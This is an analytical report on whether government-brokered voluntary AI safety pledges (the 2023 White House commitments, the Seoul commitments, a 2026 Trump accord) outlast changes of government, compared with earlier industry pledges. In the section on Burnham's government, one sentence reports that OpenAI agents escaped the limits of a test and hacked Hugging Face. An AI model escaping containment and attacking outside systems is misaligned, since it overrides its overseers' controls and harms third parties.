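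Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. Biden's officials had presented the 2023 commitments as a bridge to laws they wanted, whereas the Trump administration was in no hurry to write the future laws its accord mentions.

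### Who watches over it

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the 2026 accord came with suggestions for supervision. Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said that within days he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Reuters reported more cautiously, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that he was considering a board of ten and would soon name a new official to lead AI policy.

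Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and the other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with AI companies and many others. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure among them.

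Clayton may be the overseer Trump had in mind, but Xinhua's summary of the announcement does not list the accord among the group's tasks. The group as announced is also not the committee of ten, and it is unclear whether Trump ever appointed that committee. Reports differ slightly on who leads the group. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads, while Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, counts all four men as leaders. An employee who believed a company had skipped its audit would not know from any of this where to complain.

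Stan also reports that the group has no statutory authority. Ferguson's presence could still matter, because the FTC might treat a broken promise under the accord as a deceptive practice, as lawyers had warned it might with the 2023 commitments. Trump does not seem to have had this in mind when he signed. Duball noticed that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would handle AI misuse, but not the FTC.

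### January 2029

The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, almost 28 months after the signing, whereas Biden's commitments had only 18 months before his administration left office. The accord will otherwise be vulnerable in many of the same ways. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force without a statute, so a successor can let it disappear without asking Congress. The accord has no clause on whether the companies' promises continue. It also seems to have no rules for changing it or settling what it means, unlike a constitution, to which Trump compared it.

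The accord is also more closely tied to Trump than the 2023 commitments were to Biden. Trump signed it, which Biden had not done with the earlier commitments. Trump also named it after the White House and used a word for AI that a successor may well drop. A Democratic president might have political reasons to disown the accord. Reuters noted that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025, and that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had given it $25 million.

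Trump's successor could still disown the accord, but its wording would give a company little justification for then dropping its audits. In the text, the companies make the commitments in their own name, say that customers and the public are meant to benefit, and commit themselves whether or not the government requires anything. Zuckerberg said that the companies' leaders had drafted the principles. Trump told reporters that he had signed "as president", which would make it awkward to argue that the accord was a personal arrangement with him.

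Whether the accord lasts depends largely on what the companies set up before the next administration. Biden's White House offered only reminders of the 2023 commitments, and those ended when his staff left. A board committee with a charter and an auditor with a contract would still be in place after an inauguration. Directors can dissolve a committee, but they would have to decide to do it, and a listed company such as Meta or Nvidia would find it hard to do so unnoticed. If the companies have set up neither by January 2029, the accord will depend on their goodwill, like the 2023 commitments, which it did not replace.

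## What happened to the British-brokered pledges after the 2024 election?

Labour kept the Seoul commitments in place when it came to power in July 2024. Four more companies joined them while it was in office, and a minister told Parliament that the government expected every signatory to honour them. Labour had also promised binding rules for companies building the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not passed them, so Britain still depended on voluntary commitments. When MPs asked whether Google was keeping its commitments, the minister who replied did not say.

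### The promised bill

LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) cites Labour's 2024 manifesto promise to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models", which the party meant to do by regulating a handful of companies. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, as saying that frontier AI was subject only to voluntary codes, and that Labour would put these "on a statutory footing" and require developers by law to release their safety data. This would have gone further than the Seoul text, which lets a company withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive.

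Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, was set to announce the bill in the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation. According to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the government pulled it at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. The speech still included a sentence about seeking legislation on the most powerful models, but it did not announce a bill.

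Six months later, the technology department repeated the manifesto promise in a written answer of 15 January 2025, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It added that its proposals would "build on the voluntary commitments secured at the Seoul and Bletchley AI Summits" and put UK AISI on a permanent footing. This is probably Labour's clearest statement about the pledges it had inherited, and it implies that the government did not think they had ended with the election.

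It is less clear whether the law would have replaced the pledges. Kyle's reference to a statutory footing suggests that it would have, since a company with a legal duty to publish its safety data no longer needs to promise to do so. The phrase "build on" suggests that the law would have covered some of the commitments and left the rest as voluntary pledges. The bill never came, so ministers did not have to decide.

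Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported mounting criticism of Labour for failing to deliver binding regulation. By then the government's position was changing. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that existing regulators would deal with AI, informed by UK AISI's findings, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. In May Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs that the government was building up UK AISI, encouraging an industry that checks AI products, and "ensuring robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*).

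Regulation at the point of use means, for example, that the medicines regulator oversees AI in medicine and the financial regulator oversees AI in banking. That may be sensible for a hospital's diagnostic software, but the Seoul commitments are mostly about what developers do before a hospital or bank gets the model, such as deciding in advance which dangers would make them stop. Rules for users can't replace those commitments, so the new policy left Britain more reliant on the pledges than Kyle had intended.

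Some parliamentarians doubted that companies were keeping their pledges. In a debate in December 2025, one MP asked for a timetable for the AI bill and said that they did not completely agree with the government that AI companies were "conforming with international agreements" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The remark implies that ministers had by then told Parliament that companies were, on the whole, keeping their agreements. In late January 2026, a peer said that leading AI companies had repeatedly made safety pledges and then failed to keep them (Westminster Brief's *AI superintelligence*).

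### A longer list

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, which announced the Seoul commitments, now has a notice that it "was published under the 2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government". Like the banner on Biden's archived website, the notice dates the page but does not end any commitments. The page containing the commitments has no such notice, and civil servants kept updating it under Labour.

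Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the list on 7 February 2025, bringing it to 20 companies. Magic is an American start-up that builds AI for writing software, and MiniMax and 01.ai are Chinese developers. MLex pointed out that the additions significantly increased the number of Chinese companies on the list, where Zhipu had been the only one.

The 2024 election is irrelevant to these four companies' promises, because they made them seven months later, when Labour ministers were in charge of the list. It would be very odd if the same text, on the same page, bound MiniMax but had expired for OpenAI. If the first 16 companies' promises ended with Sunak's government, his successors' decision to keep signing companies up to them would also need explaining.

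The government added the new organisations on a Friday, three days before the Paris summit opened. Companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the summit, so either the newcomers had a weekend to write theirs or the deadline did not apply to them in the same way. In its note on the update, the government said only that it had added more organisations.

The Bletchley pledges required less continuing action. In October 2023 companies published the safety policies Donelan had asked for, which left little more to do. The Seoul frameworks then addressed many of the same issues in more detail. The main surviving part of Bletchley is the understanding about testing, which continues through UK AISI's work.

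### "Stand by their agreements"

In the summer of 2025 Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, answered three written questions about the Seoul commitments. The first was whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance. Clark (2025), in *Google*, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She said UK AISI had ongoing discussions with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, about implementing their safety frameworks. She also welcomed a recent Google framework that prioritises the risk of deception by AI models, and the company's plans to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

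An MP also asked what assessment the technology secretary had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 7 July Clark (2025), in *Google*, gave the same answer word for word. The same day an MP asked what the government was doing to ensure that every signatory honoured its commitments, and Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the first two sentences of that answer without the references to Google.

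These answers are good evidence that Labour had not disowned the pledges. A minister who saw them as only Sunak's concern would not expect companies to honour them, and Clark could have said that the government now preferred another approach but did not.

They are much weaker evidence that anyone was checking. UK AISI was talking to companies about how to implement their frameworks, which is useful, but Clark did not say that the institute would judge whether a company had kept its promise, or what would follow if it had not. If the same answer fits both "will you talk to Google?" and "has Google complied?", it can't be a judgment on whether Google complied.

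### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without its safety report, known as a model card. A Google executive said the release was experimental and the card would follow when the model became generally available. But the public could already use it.

The second complaint was about government testing. In April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google's statement had not addressed whether the company had submitted the model to UK AISI or its American counterpart. The question was fair, because Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate. The model card Google later published addressed the first complaint but not this one.

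PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, took up both. On 29 August its British branch published *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 parliamentarians from several parties. TIME, which first reported the letter, named the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron among the signatories. The letter accuses the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

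The letter relies on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, in which companies pledged to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google had eventually mentioned outside testers without saying whether UK AISI was one of them, and the letter counts this as a violation too. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who signed the letter, said Google must be transparent about who tests its systems.

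The wording of paragraph VIII supports the complaint about testers more strongly than the one about lateness. The paragraph does not require a company to give outsiders access, but it does require the company to explain who is involved, and a reference to unnamed testers explains very little. The Seoul text sets no dates apart from the deadline for safety frameworks, so Google could say that a report published three weeks late still meets the commitment. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that the release itself broke the commitments, which is true only if companies must be transparent on the day they release a model. That is a natural reading, because people need to know about a model's dangers before they start using it, but the text does not state it. The 2023 White House promise to publish a report with each significant new model supports the complaint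 about lateness much better, but British parliamentarians understandably cited the promise that their own government had brokered.

Google DeepMind told Fortune that it was fulfilling its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5. This gave the signatories part of what they wanted. However, the company did not say when the institute ran its tests, and testing after release cannot prevent the release of a dangerous model. Google accepted that the Seoul commitments still applied after Sunak left office and disputed only whether it had broken them.

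Google may not have been the worst offender, since at least one person who follows these disclosures thought Meta and xAI published far less about their tests. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which made it the obvious target for British politicians. Its location also complicates the rule that companies share sensitive details with their home government. The Seoul list gives the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", so the home government is American for the parent company but arguably British for the division that builds Gemini.

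The British government does not appear to have taken a position on whether Google broke its pledge. Clark gave her answers almost two months before the letter, and she came closest to an assessment when she welcomed Google's new framework.

### Testing by invitation

UK AISI has changed less than any other part of the arrangement. Under Labour, it has a new name but still tests models. In late 2025 it published a report on frontier AI trends, based on two years of research. Narayan told Computer Weekly that the government was working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use. In April 2026 the institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister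 says* (2026).

Labour also signed its own memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind in December. These are not legally binding, and much of their content is about using AI in public services, science and the wider economy. But they also provide for work with UK AISI. For example, OpenAI agreed to share more technical information with the institute, and Google DeepMind agreed to do joint research on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning.

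The memoranda clearly identify their parties, and because Labour negotiated them itself, they do not depend on anything Sunak's ministers obtained. But they do not repeat the central promise of the Seoul text, which is to set limits on risk and stop if a model cannot be kept within them. That promise would still apply to a company that withdrew from its memorandum.

The institute's access to models is less secure than its record suggests. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The effort included a gathering of developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations in New York. It succeeded, and by then the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini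 4 Argon. But ministers would not have needed to negotiate for weeks if the institute were entitled to this access.

Narayan did not explain why the American government was involved. One possible reason is Trump's Order 14409, which lets the government help choose who sees certain models before release. If so, an American decision could determine when a British institute can test a model, whatever the developer promised Sunak.

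### A new prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Labour stayed in office, but the change disrupted the pledges more in some ways than the 2024 election had. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he spread responsibility for technology policy across government that week. He abolished the technology department, which had sought the pledges under Donelan and had housed UK AISI. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go. Narayan became minister for AI and now attends cabinet.

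The government's tone changed quickly. Narayan told the Financial Times that it rejected "tech boosterism" and would use measures including regulation against material risks to jobs and national security, according to Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026).

That same month, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science and technology committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after this incident. She also objected to the conflict of interest in Matt Clifford taking a lobbying role with Anthropic while chairing a public research agency. Clifford had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, so someone who worked on the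 pledges for the government now works for a company that made them.

Narayan partly answered the question in his October statement, saying that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also quotes him telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

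Narayan's advice is very close to what 20 companies had already promised in the Seoul text, but his written statement does not mention those commitments. Presenting the point as advice may even weaken it, since a company can ignore a minister's advice without breaking its word.

The legislation that followed was much narrower than the manifesto had promised. The government already had a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill before Parliament to protect services such as hospitals and water supplies. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it proposed an amendment on 19 October to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, leaving the details to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as far more sweeping, giving the government very broad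 discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

If Smith is right, the clause would give Britain legal powers to do some of what UK AISI now does by invitation. It would not require a developer to set limits on risk or to stop when a model exceeds them, so most of the Seoul text would remain voluntary. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and even on which risks they should address.

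*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It noted that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that it will learn about incidents, or that any action will follow when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety. The ten gaps the committee identified include the lack of official risk thresholds and of any power to halt a release. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set the thresholds and decide when to stop. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

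Burnham has put more emphasis on an international agreement. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than humans can control it, and he wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an accord in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports using the presidency this way but warns that Britain needs the United States and China on board. An accord between governments would not in itself replace what companies promised at Seoul, which would take national laws or new promises from the companies.

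A week later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He is right that a British law cannot stop a laboratory in California or Shanghai from training a dangerous model. But Labour's manifesto had promised only binding requirements for a handful of companies, and the European Union already imposes such requirements on American developers that sell their models there.

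### South Korea

South Korea, which brokered the Seoul commitments with Britain, has also changed government. Yoon Suk Yeol, the conservative president who chaired the leaders' session with Sunak, declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office as a result. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the election of 3 June 2025. Both leaders who chaired the session were therefore out of office little more than a year after the summit.

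Unlike Britain, South Korea has passed a general law on AI. Its parliament approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, while Yoon was suspended from office, and the act took effect under Lee in January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and have a system for responding to safety incidents. In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had said he expected companies to take effective safety measures "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", which is similar to what the act requires. The new government has put off fines for at least a year.

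The act overlaps with the Seoul commitments but does not obviously supersede them. It does not require a company to specify when it would refuse to build a model at all, and the Seoul text has no clause that would end the commitments when a new law passes.

It is unclear whether Lee's government has taken any position on the commitments themselves. It does have a role under them, because two signatories, Naver and Samsung, are Korean and agreed to share with their home government, as appropriate, information that is too sensitive to publish.

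### The New Delhi commitments

India hosted the next summit after Paris, in New Delhi in February 2026. AI companies, including some of the large American ones and Indian developers such as Sarvam, made another set of voluntary commitments there. They mainly promised to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings, and to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI to help governments make policy on jobs and skills.

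These promises concern whether AI works well for people in many countries and how it affects their jobs, while the central Seoul commitments concern severe risks and who is responsible for managing them. The promises therefore neither restate nor replace the Seoul commitments, and a company can easily keep both. It would be strange to read a promise to test a model in Hindi as permission to stop testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

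Britain took part in the New Delhi summit, and Narayan had just returned from it when a human rights committee of MPs and peers questioned him, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The Seoul text had set the Paris summit as a deadline, and later summits could have been used to review the safety frameworks and ask each company what it had done about them. But the subject changed, and in New Delhi the companies made new, easier promises that a developer could keep without having a safety framework.

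## How have earlier government-brokered industry pledges fared when governments changed?

Some industry pledges have outlasted the governments that brokered them. Carmakers promised American regulators in 2015 and 2016 to fit automatic emergency brakes, and finished doing so in 2026, after three changes of president. Eight chemical companies joined a 2006 program to phase out PFOA, a long-lasting industrial chemical, and reported under the next president that they had met its goals. But England's Public Health Responsibility Deal was already failing under the government that launched it, and faded away around the 2015 election. The two American pledges had numerical targets, deadlines and a permanent agency that collected reports every year. The 2023 White House commitments have none of these, and the Seoul commitments have one deadline, which has passed.

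### Automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015 the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, called on carmakers to introduce it faster. Ten companies agreed that month and ten more in March 2016. Together they had more than 99% of the American market, according to NHTSA.

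Beuse, a senior NHTSA official, put each company's written promise on the public record in *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2016). Each company promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on at least 95% of the vehicles it built for the American market. The deadline was the production year ending in August 2023 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds, and three years later for heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds. The system had to cut a car's speed by more than 10 mph in one of two low-speed tests, or by more than 5 mph in both.

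Each carmaker also promised to report its percentage to the same public file every October from 2017. Once it had shown it met the target, it could stop reporting and expect to be "deemed as having fulfilled" its obligations. Carmakers could therefore tell when their promise was over, while the 2023 White House commitments set no such end point for the companies that made them.

Donald Trump took office ten months after the second group of carmakers joined, and his officials adopted the pledge as their own. In NHTSA's first progress report, in December 2017, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao called the spread of the brakes "good news for America's motorists and passengers". Three years later NHTSA quoted its deputy administrator, James Owens, as saying that the voluntary approach was getting the brakes into cars significantly faster than regulation would have. The pledge suited a government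 that disliked regulation, since it could take credit for safer cars without writing a rule.

The annual reports showed which automakers were behind. Ford had automatic braking on 1% of its vehicles in 2017 and 65% in 2019, according to NHTSA, and on 91% a year later. Jaguar Land Rover reported 0% for four years in a row, then 75% in 2022 and 99% in 2023, just in time for the first deadline. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) announced that all 20 companies had met that deadline, five of them in the final year. On 2 December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that they had met the second.

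The evidence is good but not perfect. The companies supply the percentages and also attest that their brakes meet the standard. IIHS had announced in 2016 that Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, would help monitor progress, and Consumer Reports was willing to criticize it. In 2017 the Consumer Reports policy director said the progress was "great news for luxury car buyers" and that only 19% of that year's models had the technology as standard. IIHS was independent of the carmakers, but it had helped broker the pledge and presumably wanted it to succeed.

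The target also had a loophole that let companies count heavy and light vehicles together, IIHS explains. General Motors was therefore already above the 95% threshold in 2023, though only 6% of its heavier vehicles had the brakes.

Some safety campaigners never wanted the voluntary pledge on automatic emergency braking. The Center for Auto Safety told NHTSA to "stop being a paper tiger" and write mandatory rules immediately (*CAS Statement on DOT Voluntary Automatic Emergency Braking Press Release*). Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024, with a deadline of September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court three days before Trump's second inauguration. Trump ordered a freeze on new regulations on his first day, and the court put the case on hold while the government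 reviewed the rule. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

The change of government in 2025 disrupted the binding rule but not the voluntary pledge. A new administration can delay a regulation by its own decision, whereas the carmakers needed nothing from Washington to keep fitting automatic brakes. This comparison makes the pledge look better than it should, though, because the rule requires far more. Cars would have to avoid hitting the vehicle in front at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in the dark. The companies that kept the pledge have resisted the rule. The pledge may also have delayed the rule by making it seem less urgent.

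### The PFOA program

In January 2006 Stephen Johnson, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under George W. Bush, wrote to eight chemical companies about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. It persists in the environment, and researchers had found it in human blood. Johnson asked each company to cut PFOA and related chemicals in its emissions and products by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010. He also asked them to commit to "working toward" elimination by 2015. In his letter to DuPont, which EPA reproduces in its *2010/15 PFOA Stewardship Program*, he conceded that cost and technology might make complete elimination impossible.

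All eight companies had sent written commitments by 1 March. Johnson had asked them to address these to him as EPA administrator, an office that would still exist after he and Bush had left. The 2023 White House text leaves open to whom the companies made their commitments. The eight companies also agreed to publish progress reports every October and to give the EPA more detailed figures in private.

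Barack Obama became president in January 2009, with a year left to meet the program's first target. His EPA kept the program and began preparing legal measures. According to EPA's *Long-Chain Perfluorinated Chemicals (PFCs) Action Plan Summary*, the agency planned to keep working with the eight companies while considering a rule to ban or restrict the chemicals that could also cover companies outside the program. EPA also published the program's interim results. ISHN's *EPA says industry is voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals*, a trade press report on those results, noted that the new administrator, Lisa Jackson, had made reducing toxic chemicals one of her top priorities.

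In January 2015 the EPA used the end of the voluntary program as the starting point for regulation. Its *Long-Chain Perfluoroalkyl Carboxylate and Perfluoroalkyl Sulfonate Chemical Substances* (2015) proposed that restarting any use of these chemicals that had stopped by the end of that year would count as a "significant new use", so companies would have to go to the EPA first. The aim was to keep phased-out chemicals from returning to the market without review, according to the agency's statement in National Law Review's *EPA’s Actions to Restrict PFOA and Similar Chemicals Yield Significant Human Health* (2015). A later government used law to protect what companies had done voluntarily for an earlier one.

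The companies filed their final reports in early 2016. EPA's *Fact Sheet*, updated in September 2026, says only that all the participating companies "state that they met" the goals. Most stopped making and importing the chemicals and switched to substitutes, and others left the business. The public can check only some of this. In the summary tables from EPA (2017), Asahi's entry for its American operations has zeros for emissions, but Arkema's has no figures, only a sentence that the company met the goals. According to the fact sheet, companies outside the program may still produce or import PFOA.

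### The Public Health Responsibility Deal

The British case is much less encouraging. In March 2011 the Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition launched the Responsibility Deal, in which businesses and other organisations in England made pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. The Health Secretary, Andrew Lansley, hoped for "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

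Drinks companies promised to put health information on more than 80% of products by the end of 2013, and to take a billion units of alcohol a year off the market by the end of 2015, mainly by selling weaker drinks. Hawkins and McCambridge (2019), in *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, report that the companies did not fully achieve either goal. Several other alcohol pledges had no deadline or measurable result, so nobody could properly evaluate them.

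A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine evaluated the whole scheme and found that it seemed to have had little or no positive effect on public health (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*). Most of the actions companies reported were apparently under way before they joined. The Deal might have prompted 26% of the actions on food, 15% on physical activity, 11% on alcohol and 7% on health at work. One participant told the researchers that its pledges "were ones we were already delivering".

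The alcohol part collapsed before any election. Six health organisations refused to join at the start, partly because of the industry's role. In 2012 the government said it would set a minimum price per unit of alcohol in England, which the industry opposed, but it dropped the plan in summer 2013. Most of the remaining health bodies, including Cancer Research UK, resigned in protest. The alcohol group kept meeting in 2014 in the hope that those bodies would return, and then, as Hawkins and McCambridge put it, "formally disbanded in 2015 with limited publicity".

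In May 2015 the Conservatives won a majority and governed without the Liberal Democrats. It is less clear when the rest of the Deal ended. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a review of such schemes, dates it from 2011 to 2015. But *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* counted 776 partners on the Deal's website in June 2015, after steady growth, and Knai and colleagues gave the same number in May 2017, so probably nobody was updating the list any more. The new government seems to have let the Deal lapse without telling the 776 organisations whether they were still expected to keep their pledges.

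The same party led both governments, so this is only a weak test of a change of power. If anything, the outcome is more striking because the Deal faded without a hostile successor ending it.

### Would companies have done it anyway?

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, gives an example from Germany in its summary of case studies of voluntary environmental programs. In 1995 German industry promised to cut its fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 it had fulfilled most of its commitments. But when researchers looked at cement makers, the one industry with enough historical data, they found that fuel efficiency had improved at about the promised annual rate over the previous two decades.

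The EPA's 33/50 program also spanned a change of president. It launched in 1991, under George H. W. Bush, and encouraged companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. By 1995, two years after Bill Clinton took office, releases had fallen well below the target. The program did not cause the whole decline. The total was measured from 1988, so it included three years of cuts from before the program existed, and other laws and treaties drove some of the rest. Several studies linked participation to lower releases, but one that left out two chemicals covered by an international treaty found that participation led to higher releases.

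The carmakers, too, may have acted for reasons other than their pledge. IIHS and Consumer Reports gave better ratings to models with good automatic brakes. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had put them on nearly all their vehicles by 2017, five years before the pledge required it, so it cannot have put much pressure on them. The pledge more plausibly influenced General Motors, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover, which all sharply increased the share of their vehicles with the brakes in the year of the deadline. But NHTSA also proposed its binding rule that year, and the companies may have been preparing for it.

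Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the threat of regulation matters. In *Scoping Review of Evaluations of Voluntary Agreements Between Government and Business*, Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues (2012) reviewed 47 papers on 36 agreements and found that some of the most effective were hardly voluntary, because companies faced heavy costs for staying out or falling short. In Belgium, battery makers agreed in 1997 to meet targets for collecting and recycling used batteries or pay a fine and an environmental tax. They always met or nearly met the targets. Australia's Greenhouse Challenge had independent checks but no sanctions, and most companies chose cheap projects or ones they would have done anyway.

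The case studies in Resources suggest that threats and rewards matter less. The energy programs with the strongest incentives had the largest effects, but even these cut emissions by less than 10%, and typically by about 5%. Incentives affected how many companies joined much more. Britain offered businesses an 80% rebate on an energy tax if they agreed to targets, and nearly all eligible businesses signed up. Bryden and colleagues report 88% compliance in the first period, but the cuts beyond business as usual were apparently modest.

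If a threat works mainly by getting companies to join, losing it after an election should matter less than one might fear. The braking pledge fits this, since most carmakers made their fastest progress during Trump's first term, when there was little sign of a federal rule. The alcohol pledges fit less well. Health groups left after the government withdrew its threat on prices, and the companies missed their two main targets. The pledges probably differed because a company needs more outside pressure to keep a promise that reduces its sales, as taking a billion units of alcohol off the market does, while better brakes help sell cars.

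### How the AI commitments compare

The table compares the three main cases with the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments on five features that might explain why a pledge survives.

| Feature | Car braking | PFOA | Responsibility Deal | 2023 White House | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, measurable target | Yes | Yes for 2010, looser for 2015 | For a few pledges | No | One: publish safety frameworks by February 2025 |
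| Permanent agency keeping the record | Yes | Yes | Apparently not after mid-2015 | No | Partly: British officials update the list of companies |
| Independent monitor | Yes, but using companies' figures | No | Yes: university researchers | No | No |
| Threat of regulation | Weak at first, strong from 2021 | Strong | Weak, especially after 2013 | Some in 2023, weaker federally since 2025 | Weak: Britain promised a law but has not passed it |
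| Commercial reasons to comply | Strong | Some: companies could sell substitutes | Weak where pledges would cut sales | Mixed | Mixed |

An independent monitor does not seem to have been decisive. The PFOA program survived without one, and the Responsibility Deal failed despite thorough monitoring, which mainly served to document the failure. The lack of a monitor in the 2023 White House text is therefore a weakness, but it may not be the most important one.

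The agency looks more important. NHTSA and the EPA have permanent staff who kept asking for the next report after the politicians had left, and each report gave a new minister or administrator something to announce. The White House had no equivalent staff, and the people who obtained the 2023 commitments worked for Biden and left with him. The AI testing agreements fit this pattern. They belonged to an institute inside NIST, a permanent agency, and survived the change of administration in altered form.

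Companies have stronger commercial reasons to keep some promises than others. An AI company has strong reasons to guard its model weights, which are worth a great deal of money, and to test its models, since most customers would prefer a tested one. It has much less reason to publish a model's flaws on the day of release. The Seoul promise most like the billion-unit alcohol pledge is the one not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot keep within limits. Keeping it could mean giving up a product while rivals sell theirs, and neither Britain nor South Korea has a law that would make the rivals stop too.

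These comparisons support only modest conclusions. Three or four cases are too few to separate the effects of the features, especially as the braking pledge had most of them and the Responsibility Deal had few. The selection is also biased. A pledge with annual reports and a public file is easy to study 20 years later, but a forgotten one leaves few records, so the well-documented cases will tend to exaggerate how much record-keeping helps a pledge survive.

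These cases also differ from the AI commitments in that none of the successors was hostile to the pledge it inherited. Trump's officials liked the carmakers' promise because it was voluntary, and Obama's EPA wanted less PFOA. The cases are therefore better evidence about neglect than about outright opposition. Evidence about neglect is perhaps more useful here, since neither Trump nor Labour has told AI companies to stop keeping their promises. Canada's AI code also continued, at least at first, after the bill it was meant to precede died.

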